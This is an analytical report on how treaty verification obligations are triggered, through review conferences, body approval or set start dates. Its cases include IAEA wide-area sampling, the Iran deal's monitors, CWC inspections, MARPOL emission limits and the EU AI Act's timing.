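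Participation has been low. In the early 2010s about 70 of the roughly 165 parties, a little over 40 per cent, submitted a report each year. The share rose to just over half in the early 2020s. A state that does not report faces no penalty, and some small governments have nobody to fill in the forms.

A report can also look accurate and be false. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. But the 1991 review added the form on past programmes, and Russia used it in 1992 to acknowledge that an offensive programme had existed. The admission was incomplete and depended on a new government's decision.

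Review conferences also set out how parties could use Article V, under which they promise to consult one another about problems. The 1986 and 1991 conferences agreed that any party could call a formal meeting of all the parties. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, which the United States denied. The parties examined the evidence but could not reach a firm conclusion. In 2006 the sixth review conference created a three-person support unit to collect the annual reports and help governments prepare them.

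These changes were easier to adopt because they did not require ratification, but for the same reason they gave no one the right to enter a laboratory.

### The 2026 non-proliferation review

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already has a verification system, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. But the treaty's review conferences have done no better recently than those on biological weapons.

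The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, the last of which included a disputed sentence that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran. Iran rejected that criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet did not put the text to a decision, so no state had to block it formally.

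The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia opposed it and China objected to taking one part out of the package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran among the opponents. The conference did not agree on how to improve the review process.

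This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The parties last agreed on a substantive outcome in 2010 (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Their legal obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

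### Missing tools or easy vetoes

A lack of good verification tools may partly explain these thin results in the case of biological weapons. VEREX found no measure that could settle a compliance question by itself, and the United States made a similar point when it rejected the protocol. But VEREX also found that some measures would help, and the protocol would have combined several of them. An agreement was still possible, though the lack of better tools made it easier to oppose.

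The explanation does not fit the other treaties. Inspectors have measured nuclear material for decades, and none of the three recent non-proliferation reviews failed because of inadequate instruments. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a network of laboratories, yet its 2018 and 2023 reviews also ended without an agreed final document.

A second explanation is that the treaties set no default outcome for a review that reaches no decision. The existing rules continue, so a state that likes them can keep them by refusing to agree. It does not have to oppose better verification openly, because a dispute about Iran or export licences will block the whole document. For this reason, Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that non-proliferation reviews should not focus on regional issues. Even an argument about who may attend can be enough.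 In November 2026, a dispute over observers' rights disrupted a conference on autonomous weapons (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

The 1995 non-proliferation conference comes close to a controlled test of how voting rules affect outcomes. The treaty required the parties to decide that year, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. The same delegates also had to review how the treaty was working, but by consensus. They extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote because everyone knew a majority was in favour, but failed to agree on a review document. The voting rule does not fully explain the difference, because the stakes were much higher for the extension and the United States lobbied hard for it.

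Voting rules also help only if states are willing to use them. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the treaty's Secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. At the review conference that began that November, they had the same right to vote but sought consensus on the final document and failed to reach it. On this evidence, the lack of a default explains more than the lack of tools, but an objector can still block a decision if the majority won't vote.

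### Keeping the subject alive

Supporters of reviews can reply that verification took decades to become negotiable in other fields too, and that parties need to keep discussing it in the meantime. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 biological weapons review, said that it broke a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda. Without regular reviews, the parties might not have had that opportunity. The Seabed Treaty's parties have not met to review it since 1989.

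Reviews also train people. Through VEREX, governments examined measures that many had never studied, and negotiators can still use its report as a starting point. Sponsorship paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August 2026 session. But expertise fades if nobody uses it, and few of the scientists who took part in VEREX can still be working for their governments.

The reviews may eventually lose support if they keep failing. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

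## Obligations that start when a body approves a tool

With an approval trigger, states accept a new check when they join the treaty and leave only the tool's approval for later, whereas at a review conference they have to negotiate each new check from scratch. In 1997 the member states of the IAEA, whose inspectors check nuclear material, agreed on a clause with this kind of trigger for a method of searching whole regions for traces of secret nuclear work. The agency's Board of Governors has to approve the method first, and by late 2024 it had still not done so.

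### What "present or future technology" covered

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA verify the state's nuclear material. These agreements follow a model from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 6 requires the agency to take full account of technological developments and to monitor the flow of nuclear material with instruments at certain strategic points "to the extent that present or future technology permits".

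The agency can therefore replace a film camera at a strategic point with a digital one without a new agreement. Paragraph 74 similarly lets inspectors use other objective methods that have been shown to be technically feasible. In 1996 the US delegation said the Board had approved a new technology under this model only twice, so the agency's staff had evidently introduced most equipment without a Board decision. The Open Skies parties, by contrast, needed nine years to approve one digital camera.

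Paragraph 6 lets the agency modernise its instruments but does not expand where inspectors may use them. That limit became obvious in 1991, when the agency learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had done some of the work in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history funded by the US Department of Energy.

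In 1993 the Secretariat began Programme 93+2, a review it meant to finish within two years, before the treaty's 1995 extension conference. In May 1995 it sorted its proposals into measures that existing agreements allowed and measures that needed new legal authority. The first group included remote transmission of readings from cameras and other instruments.

Environmental sampling was in both groups. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium that indicate what work has gone on there. The agency could already take samples in any building that inspectors had a right to enter, but it needed new authority to take them in other buildings, even nearby ones.

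Swipe sampling under the existing agreements soon became routine. By 2007 the agency was taking 800 to 1,000 swipes a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*.

The agency could have interpreted its agreements more boldly. They oblige it to verify that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, so arguably they must also give it the means to do so. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the history, describe how governments responded when the Secretariat raised this argument in 1995. Spain was sympathetic and suggested that the Board could issue a declaration interpreting the agreements. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements needed an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. The Secretariat advised caution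 because each agreement has two parties and the agency cannot interpret it alone.

The member states wrote a new legal instrument, which spared them a long argument about the agency's existing powers. But because the extra powers were in a separate protocol, a state that declined to join it could say that the agency lacked those powers on its territory. Rosenthal and colleagues think the protocol's existence implies this politically, and perhaps legally too.

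### How wide-area sampling acquired its condition

The Board approved the new standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997, and about 140 states now have a protocol in force. Article 9 covers wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of locations to learn whether anyone is doing undeclared nuclear work anywhere in a region. A state must give the agency access to the locations the agency specifies. But the agency "shall not seek such access until" the Board has approved the use of the method and the procedures for it, and the agency has consulted the state.

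The Secretariat's drafts had no such condition. In March 1996 Mexico called the proposal excessive and said the agency should sample wide areas only when it had full confidence in the method and the states concerned would save money. China wanted to leave the method out of the protocol because it was unproven and raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. Several European governments doubted its value in a region where countries with very different nuclear industries lie close together and share rivers.

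They had some reason for doubt. *Environmental monitoring safeguards applications* reports that the agency had run field trials of environmental monitoring in 11 countries, but mostly close to nuclear plants. The trials showed that sampling could reveal undeclared work at declared sites, but provided much less evidence about whether it could find a hidden plant from far away.

In January 1997 Germany proposed a separate article under which states would accept the method but the agency could not use it until the Board approved it. Britain suggested making cost-effectiveness a condition of approval, and Belgium, Spain and Germany wanted technical feasibility as well. The United States opposed putting either condition in the text. Germany gave way, and the chairman left both out.

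The negotiators considered a test for approval but dropped it. Rosenthal and colleagues expect the Board to consider feasibility and cost anyway, and they are probably right. But the protocol does not specify how reliable or cheap the method must be, or require anyone to assess its reliability or cost.

Belgium also questioned whether a binding text should contain provisions whose full implications nobody yet knew. The US delegation replied that legal texts often provide for future possibilities. The Secretariat added that the wording would make an amendment unnecessary if the technology improved. Belgium then asked for the duty to consult the state, and the chairman added it. The duty does not require the state's agreement.

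Suppose the Board approved the method and the agency chose 20 sites in one country for air samplers. If one site was on a private farm whose owner had a constitutional right to refuse, the government would have to make "every reasonable effort" to meet the agency's needs at another location. The government could not refuse all 20 sites on the grounds that it disliked the Board's decision.

A single objector on the Board could not block approval either. The Board has 35 members and decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. It prefers consensus but votes on contentious matters. In June 2025, for example, it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. A majority vote to approve wide-area sampling would activate a duty that most of the roughly 140 states with a protocol have already accepted, and the protocol itself requires no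 further ratification.

### The lighter trigger in Article 6

Article 6 of the protocol covers the methods that inspectors may use during "complementary access", the extra visits that the protocol allows. It lists familiar methods, such as visual observation and radiation detectors. For most visits it also permits new methods, as "other objective measures", provided that they have proved technically feasible, the Board has agreed to their use and the agency has consulted the state.

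Six states, including Algeria, Belgium and Egypt, wanted each new measure to require the agreement of the state concerned. Slovakia worried that unfamiliar equipment might harm public health, the environment or property. The Secretariat preferred Board approval to the consent of each state, because Board approval would produce the same rules everywhere. The United States opposed both ideas and wanted to keep the older test, technical feasibility, as the only requirement. Greece warned that the Board would waste time on technical detail, and New Zealand feared delay.

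Germany again supplied the compromise, under which the Board would agree to a measure once, in general, rather than each time inspectors used it. Germany also explained that "agreed" meant "reviewed without objection", and no delegation disputed this. On this reading, the Secretariat can present a new detector to the Board and start using it without a formal decision if no governor objects. If one does object, the Board can presumably settle the matter by majority vote.

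The rule is different at locations that the state has not declared. Inspectors may take environmental samples there if they need to resolve a question about the state's declarations. If the samples do not resolve the question, the inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. They need the state's own agreement to use any newer method, so the state can veto new tools in the places where it might have hidden something.

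### What the method can find, and at what cost

Most research on wide-area sampling concerns krypton-85, a radioactive noble gas. To obtain plutonium for a bomb, a state must dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. This releases krypton-85, which is hard to filter out.

Japanese measurements show that krypton-85 can reveal reprocessing at a moderate distance. Between 1995 and 2001, a laboratory at Tsukuba recorded levels of the gas 60 kilometres from the Tokai reprocessing plant. The larger peaks matched the plant's releases, and the peaks stopped while the plant was shut. An analysis of the data suggested that the laboratory would very probably have detected the separation of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, if the work took no more than 190 days. However, the plant was nearby and its location was known.

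To find a plant in an unknown place, the agency could build a permanent network of automatic stations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials put the cost at about $1 million per station, plus $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run it. The number needed depends on how far away a station can detect a plume. A country of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, would need 100 stations on a square grid if they had to be 100 kilometres apart. These would cost $100 million to build and $10 million to $50 million a year to run. At 300 kilometres apart, the country would need about 11 stations, at roughly a ninth of the cost. The agency's annual budget for all its verification work worldwide is about €160 million.

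Another approach is to take air samples at random places and times, perhaps from aircraft. If a plume covers an area *a* out of a total land area *A*, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − *a*/*A*. The chance that at least one of *n* samples hits it is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − *a*/*A*)ⁿ

In *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) calculated that the plume from an imaginary plant in South America separating 8 kilograms of plutonium a week would be detectable over about 175,000 of Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. A thousand samples would have a 69 per cent chance of hitting the plume, and a hundred samples an 11 per cent chance. If the plant took a month to separate 8 kilograms, a thousand samples would have only about a 15 per cent chance, according to the slides for the same work (Schöppner, Walker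 and Glaser, 2015).

South America was a favourable case because the krypton-85 level there fluctuates little. Decades of reprocessing have raised the background level in both hemispheres, but all the working plants are in the Northern Hemisphere, where their fresh plumes make the level rise and fall. When the researchers moved the imaginary plant to central France, its emissions could not be distinguished from those of existing plants. In the North American Great Plains, strong winds diluted the imaginary plant's emissions too quickly.

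A search is more likely to detect undeclared reprocessing if it covers one region instead of the whole world. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, estimated that about 50 air samples a day, or more than 18,000 a year, could cover 10 million square kilometres, an area slightly larger than China, with 90 per cent certainty. Detecting small plants would require about three times as many samples.

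The method also misses the other main route to a bomb, which is enriching uranium in centrifuges. Centrifuges release so little material that the panel, in its 2007 report, judged wide-area sampling unable to detect them. Even a cheap krypton network would not have revealed a secret enrichment plant like the ones Iran built.

### Waiting for the Board

The IAEA and six member states were already studying whether wide-area environmental sampling would work while Committee 24, which drafted the protocol, was debating Article 9. The study ran from 1996 to 1998 and found air sampling more promising than sampling soil, water or vegetation. It warned that costs "could be high", depending on the region, the type of plant and the false-alarm rate the agency would accept. According to *Results of an In-Field Validation Exercise in Support of Wide-Area Environmental Sampling* (Jubin, Dougan and colleagues,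 2024), the last major review, completed in 1999, found the method too costly at the time.

The negotiators had tied the obligation to approval of a tool still under study, and the study gave no strong reason to use it. Article 9 did not require the Secretariat to try again or the Board to reconsider the method. The agency had still not used the method in 2007, and in 2019 the method was still "not approved as a routine inspection tool", according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), which adds that the agency usually reserves it for cases of specific concern. Article 9 makes no exception for such cases. The agency did sample water over a wide area in Iraq, as *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* notes, but the UN Security Council had given it special powers there after the 1991 war.

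Some researchers have since looked for cheaper methods. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024) proposes a laboratory in a lorry trailer that could collect and analyse samples on the road. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's nuclear weapons and non-proliferation programmes, has paid for computer simulations and a field trial in Idaho in May and June 2023.

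For the trial, researchers from several US laboratories released non-radioactive particles containing ruthenium and iron from a chimney. They placed collectors at six sites between 0.6 and 36.5 kilometres away. It rained almost every day in the first week of releases, and about 90 per cent of the ruthenium stuck inside the equipment before leaving the chimney. The collectors still worked, and in one set of samples from the second week, the researchers counted about 40 ruthenium particles at 0.6 kilometres, 13 at 1.3 kilometres and 4 at 4.6 kilometres.

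The trial showed that the collectors could survive bad weather and pick up a known material from a known chimney. IAEA staff visited during the releases. Finding an unknown plant would be much harder. The researchers planned further trials with other materials. Jubin and colleagues expect the Board to want proof that the method is feasible and cost-effective before approving it, so the two conditions the negotiators left out in 1997 are still the practical obstacles.

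### A second gate in American law

Board approval alone would not allow wide-area sampling in the United States. The US protocol lets the government exclude activities and places of direct national security significance, and Congress set further conditions based on that exclusion in a law of 18 December 2006.

The U.S. Code's *Notification to Congress of IAEA Board approval of wide-area environmental sampling* requires the President to notify Congress within 30 days after any Board approval, though Congress cannot block anything at this stage. The notice must describe the approved techniques, assess what they can detect and state whether the agency may use them in the United States.

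The next section of the code, *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling*, is much stricter. The government may not permit sampling at any location until the President has reported to Congress on that proposal. The President must find that the sampling is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared work in a state without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The United States must also have either requested the sampling or had enough opportunity to consult the agency.

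Sampling American air will rarely be necessary for finding a secret plant in another country. In section 8154, Congress also barred the President from relying on the most likely political argument, that sampling is necessary because it would set a good example or build political support for sampling elsewhere.

The direct loss to verification is small, since the United States already has nuclear weapons and the method is for finding secret programmes in states without them. But during the negotiations, states such as Germany and Japan based their acceptance of the protocol partly on whether the nuclear powers would accept some of its measures. A government reluctant to host samplers could cite the American conditions, and its parliament could try to copy them.

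### The enrichment monitor at Natanz

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries required fewer steps before an obligation began. Iran promised that for at least 15 years it would let the IAEA use online enrichment monitors and electronic seals, which the deal named, and other modern technologies that the agency had approved and certified. Neither Iran nor the Board had to vote on each device. The only other requirement was that the technologies be in line with internationally accepted IAEA practice, which would have given Iran grounds to resist a device that the agency used nowhere else.

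An online enrichment monitor sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas. One sensor counts gamma rays from uranium-235, the type of uranium needed for a bomb, while others measure the gas's pressure and temperature to determine the total amount of uranium. The monitor continuously calculates the enrichment level, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to total uranium. Previously, inspectors had to take samples and wait for laboratory results. The agency had a monitor working at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2016, six months after the deal.

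Security Council Resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, asked the IAEA's Director General to report as soon as the agency had verified that Iran had taken a list of nuclear steps. The Council's earlier sanctions would end when it received that report, which gave Iran a strong reason to cooperate. This was also an approval trigger, and it took effect on 16 January 2016. The steps were specific, one official had to certify them, and no state could vote against the result.

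The inspectors relied on the two tools that the deal named. The open-ended promise to accept other technologies had little effect, though the deal did not operate in full for long. The United States left it in 2018. Iran stopped carrying out the deal's extra monitoring measures in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the enrichment monitor at Natanz and many cameras. Iran's promise was political and not part of a treaty, and a trigger for installing a monitor does not prevent its later removal.

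### The ozone parties decide that a ban is not feasible

Article 4(4) of the Montreal Protocol shows the effect a deadline can have. The protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so that factories could not escape the controls by moving there. Banning imports of the controlled chemicals was simple, and banning imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators, was manageable. The parties adopted a list of such goods in 1991.

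Goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them were harder to control. Electronics factories, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a chemical called CFC-113, which evaporated, so a customs officer could not tell by looking at a radio whether its maker had used it. Article 4(4) therefore gave the parties five years from the protocol's entry into force to "determine the feasibility" of restricting imports of these goods. If they found it feasible, they had to draw up a list, and any party that did not object to the list would have a year to restrict imports of the goods on it.

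The protocol had entered into force on 1 January 1989, so the deadline was the start of 1994. In November 1993, at their meeting in Bangkok, the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. There was also less need for one by then, because well over a hundred states had joined and the developed countries had agreed to stop producing these chemicals by 1996.

The parties never had to impose the ban, but the clause led them to decide on time, so states and companies had a decision after five years. Under Article 9 of the Additional Protocol, they were still waiting for one after 27 years.

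### What makes a trigger fire

| Trigger | Test | Deadline | Work on the tool | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area sampling, Article 9 | None | None | One agency study, then national projects | IAEA Board, by majority | No approval by late 2024 |
| Iran deal's technology clause | The agency's own approval and certification | None, but sanctions relief depended on the agency's report | Mostly complete before the deal | The agency | Monitor working within six months |
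| Ozone trade ban, Article 4(4) | "Feasibility", which the protocol did not define | Five years | The treaty's expert panels were available | The parties, by two-thirds if they could not reach consensus | Found not feasible in 1993 |

Three cases are too few to prove much, and the tools were very different. The Iranian monitor had to measure gas in a pipe at a known plant, while wide-area sampling has to find an unknown plant anywhere in a country. Better drafting could not have made krypton-85 easier to detect over France. Still, the comparison suggests which parts of a trigger matter.

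Approval needs a voting rule that no single objector can block, but Article 9 has such a rule and it has not been enough. A majority rule helps only when somebody puts a proposal to the vote. It is still better than the mutual agreement that Algeria and others wanted for new inspection measures, which would have let any host refuse any device. States that benefit from the older rules might also have an incentive to block approval.

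A deadline makes a body consider whether to approve a tool, as it did in Bangkok, but it doesn't guarantee approval. A body in a hurry may reject a tool for lack of evidence, so a budget for trials is important. The American trial in Idaho came 24 years after the 1999 review, and Article 9 did not require the IAEA to pay for an earlier one. Over much of the same period, the test-ban treaty's Preparatory Commission had money and staff for noble-gas detectors and installed about 30.

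A named test determines what the evidence has to show. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a body withheld approval because the tool is poor or because its members dislike the consequences. A test also protects cautious states. Mexico wanted full confidence in wide-area sampling and lower costs for the states concerned, and it could have asked for a test with numbers for both.

A version of Article 9 with all four features might have read:

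> By 2002, and every five years after that, the Agency shall test wide-area sampling at its own expense. The method passes if it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the separation of 8 kilograms of plutonium within 190 days in a region of one million square kilometres, at a cost of no more than $5 million a year. The Board shall vote on its use, by simple majority, within a year of each test.

Judging by the 1999 review, the method would probably have been too expensive to pass in 2002. The Board would then have had a published reason to reject it, engineers would have had a target price, and the agency would have had to test the method again in 2007.

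## Obligations that start on a set date unless the parties stop them

The IAEA's Board left wide-area sampling unused for 27 years by never approving it. By contrast, an obligation with a set start date begins if the parties do nothing, so the states that want a delay have to win a vote.

Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, all of them vote, and decisions need a two-thirds majority. If the parties must approve a new monitor before it is used, approval takes 40 votes, so 21 opponents can keep it out. If the monitor instead starts on a set date unless the parties postpone it, postponement takes 40 votes, so 21 supporters can keep the date. If the treaty requires consensus, a single state can block approval in the first case and postponement in the second.

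A government that doubts a verification technology will be ready by the set date has good reason to resist such a clause, or to ask for a review before that date. If the treaty includes a review, how firm the date is depends largely on what the review can change.

### Inspections at ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention set a date for inspections to begin at the plants that worried its negotiators least. Many factories make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules, for products such as plastics and paints, but some could switch to making weapons. Part IX of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* required parties to declare these sites within 30 days of joining. Inspections would start at the beginning of the fourth year after the treaty entered into force, unless the Conference, at its regular session in the third year, "decides otherwise".

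The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, so the start date for these inspections was 29 April 2000. The Conference could have stopped them at its session in the summer of 1999. Before that session, the Director-General had to report on the Secretariat's experience with declarations and with inspections of more sensitive plants. The Conference did not postpone the start, and inspections began in 2000.

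The parties also knew roughly how much inspection they were accepting. An inspection could last only 24 hours unless both sides agreed to extend it, and no site could receive more than two a year under these rules. Each country's combined yearly limit for these plants and those that make the least restricted scheduled chemicals was three inspections plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites could receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more could receive up to 20.

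Two neighbouring paragraphs gave the same 1999 session other decisions to make. Paragraph 24 let the Conference divide inspection resources between two kinds of plant, and left the division to the Secretariat if the Conference did nothing. Paragraph 25 said that the Conference "shall decide" how parties could propose sites for inspection, but set no default if it did not. The parties failed to agree on this, and years later the Secretariat was still selecting sites without their proposals. The inspections went ahead because they did not depend on a new agreement.

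The parties approve the number of inspections each year with the budget, so the start date did not determine how many would take place. The Secretariat inspected a few dozen of these plants a year at first. By the late 2010s, they accounted for about 170 of roughly 240 industry inspections a year. With more than 4,000 sites open to inspection, a typical site would be inspected about once in 25 years. Some developing countries with large chemical industries had argued for concentrating inspections on plants that handle scheduled chemicals.

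This was an easy case for a dated start because the inspectors needed no new technology and could use methods they had already practised for three years at other plants.

### Two review clauses for ships

MARPOL, the shipping pollution treaty, set start dates for requirements that depended on technology and fuel not yet widely available. Its Annex VI covers air pollution, and in 2008 the parties agreed to much stricter limits on sulphur in fuel and nitrogen oxides from engines. Although these limits are not verification rules, the parties faced the same question of whether to fix a date before industry was ready. They wrote a different review clause for each limit (IMO, *Annex VI Air Pollution*).

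| | Sulphur in fuel | Nitrogen oxides ("Tier III") |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2016 |
| Who had to comply | All ships at once | New ships, in designated control areas |
| Review due | By 2018 | 2012–13 |
| Question | Would enough suitable fuel be available? | What was the status of the technology? |
| Possible change | Delay to 1 January 2025 if the parties decided compliance was "not possible" | Adjust the dates "if proven necessary" |

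### The sulphur date holds

The sulphur rule cut the limit for fuel used outside the control areas from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Refineries would have to supply large amounts of cleaner fuel, and shipowners did not want to be legally required to buy fuel that ports could not sell them. The clause therefore required a group of experts to study supply, demand and market trends for the parties.

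The official study, led by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, found that refineries could supply enough fuel by 2020, but a rival study for shipping and oil industry groups found that they could not. On 28 October 2016, the parties' environment committee at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) decided that the limit would take effect on 1 January 2020 (IMO, *Effective date of implementation of the fuel oil standard in regulation 14.1.3*, 2016).

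The committee had no legal need to act, because the 2020 start date already applied unless the parties found compliance impossible. But its decision ended speculation about a delay to 2025 more than three years before the limit began. A refinery considering an expensive new unit no longer had to worry that its customers could burn the old fuel for another five years.

The organisation used the remaining time to draw up a standard form for ships that could not obtain suitable fuel, so that a shortage at one port would not be a reason to delay the rule everywhere. In October 2018 the committee also adopted a ban on carrying non-compliant fuel, except on ships with equipment to clean their exhaust, according to IMO. The ban makes checking easier because an inspector can test the fuel in a ship's tanks instead of having to prove what the ship burned at sea.

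The limit started on time. The parties had the option of one delay to a fixed date and did not use it.

### The nitrogen oxide date nearly slips

The Tier III rule required engines to emit 80 per cent less nitrogen oxide than the first international standard allowed. For the slowest engines, the limit fell from 17 grams per kilowatt-hour to 3.4. The most common way to meet it is selective catalytic reduction, in which the ship sprays urea into the exhaust and a catalyst turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. By 2008, power stations had used this method for decades and some ships had it, but engine makers still had work to do before they could offer it widely.

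A review group worked from July 2011 to February 2013 and recommended keeping the 2016 date. At the committee's meeting in May 2013, Russia proposed 2021 instead. It wanted any acceptable technology to work over an engine's whole operating range, cost a reasonable amount and not harm the competitiveness of ports. Several delegations supported Russia. The committee agreed to 2021, although according to IMO ten states, including the United States, Japan and Germany, reserved their positions. The committee's report doesn't include a vote count.

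The review clause made this easier, because "if proven necessary" did not specify what would count as proof. The review group asked whether the technology existed, while Russia asked whether it was good and cheap enough. The clause also did not limit the length of a delay.

But the committee had only approved a draft amendment in 2013. It still had to adopt the text at its next meeting, and the old date would stand until the amendment took effect. In December, before that meeting, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Japan and the United States answered Russia in IMO's *Comments to the approval at MEPC 65 of amendments* (2013).

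The five states argued that costs and port competition were outside the technical review the parties had ordered. They also reported that more than 500 ships had used catalytic reduction over the previous 20 years, and that fitting Tier III equipment to a container ship would add about $0.7 million to $1.5 million, or 1 to 2 per cent, to its price. Some delegations worried that urea would release carbon dioxide. The five states calculated that it would add 5.3 grams per kilowatt-hour to the roughly 597 grams the engine already emitted, an increase of less than 1 per cent.

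By then, companies were also defending the date. Engine makers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing for 2016, and the delay would make them wait five more years to start recovering the money. European shipbuilders opposed the delay too. An approval trigger gives companies less reason to make such investments, because they cannot know when, or whether, anyone will have to buy the product.

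At the meeting that ended on 4 April 2014, most delegations that spoke wanted to keep 2016, while others still wanted 2021 (IMO 2014). The final amendment followed the main idea of a compromise proposed by Norway and the Marshall Islands. It kept the 2016 date for the two existing control areas, off North America and in the US Caribbean. In any future area, the limit would apply only to ships built after the committee adopted that area, or after a later date the committee chose. Some large yachts got five extra years, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), 66th session* (2014).

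The supporters of delay therefore got part of what they wanted. A ship built in 2018 would have had to meet Tier III in any control area under the 2008 text, however recently the parties had created the area. Under the 2014 text, it can sail in the Baltic and North Sea areas indefinitely without meeting Tier III, because the limit there covers only ships built from 1 January 2021, the date Russia had proposed.

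### What happened after the date

Eight states, including the United States, Germany and Norway, found in IMO's *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI* (2024) that the limit had started on time but had cut pollution much less than they expected.

For these rules, a ship's construction date is generally the day the builder lays its keel, which can be years before completion. Shipyards laid huge numbers of keels in 2015 and were still finishing ships on them in 2022 or later. Most ships completed from 2016 onwards that called at US ports had 2015 keels, so they did not have to meet Tier III. The same thing happened in Europe before the 2021 date. Only 21 per cent of ships over 5,000 gross tonnes completed in 2021 and 2022 had both a keel laid late enough for Tier III to apply and a Tier III certificate. Spain had warned in 2014 that different dates for different areas could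 encourage owners to use older ships.

Ships with Tier III engines often exceeded the limit as well. In the North Sea and Baltic, only about a third of the emissions researchers measured remotely from these ships were within it, and more than half of the ships observed exceeded even the older, weaker standard. Catalytic reduction needs hot exhaust, so the equipment usually switches off when an engine runs below a quarter of its power, as it often does near ports. In US waters in 2021, Tier III engines spent about 38 per cent of their operating time below that level.

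Russia and its supporters had raised this problem in 2013. The five states had replied that engineers could keep the exhaust hot enough, and the eight states still thought so in 2024. But the official engine test did not measure emissions below a quarter of full power, so manufacturers had little reason to make the equipment work at those levels. Owners also saved money on urea whenever the equipment was off.

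Inspectors could do little about it. The negotiators had considered continuous monitoring of emissions before 2008 but chose certificates and a record book, so port inspectors often had to rely on paperwork, even when a sensor on a drone or a bridge had detected high emissions. The 2013 review had examined whether suitable engines would exist by 2016, and they did. It had not examined whether the test matched normal use, or how inspectors would catch a ship that switched the equipment off.

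The eight states contrast this with the separate sulphur limits in control areas, where two studies found very good compliance. The states attribute that compliance partly to the limits applying to all ships at once. A verification treaty could have the same problem as Tier III if it required monitors only at facilities built after a certain date, because owners would have an incentive to start construction early. Applying the duty to every facility from the same day removes that incentive, though it costs more at the start.

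### The European Union removes a trigger

The European Union recently chose between an approval trigger and a dated start for its 2024 AI Act. Among the systems the law allows on the market, "high-risk" systems face the strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Some high-risk systems make decisions about people, for example in recruitment or credit scoring. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The original law applied the duties to the first group from 2 August 2026 and to the second from 2 August 2027.

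Companies were waiting for technical standards that would turn these general duties into specific requirements. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start depend on the standards. The duties would begin six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or other support, such as guidelines, were available for the first group, and twelve months after that decision for the second. If it made no such decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

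The Commission's approval of the standards would have triggered the obligations, with a final deadline in case approval came late or not at all. Had the Commission approved the standards on 1 March 2027, recruitment systems would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and medical devices from 1 March 2028. Approval after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for recruitment systems, because their final deadline would have passed before the six months were up.

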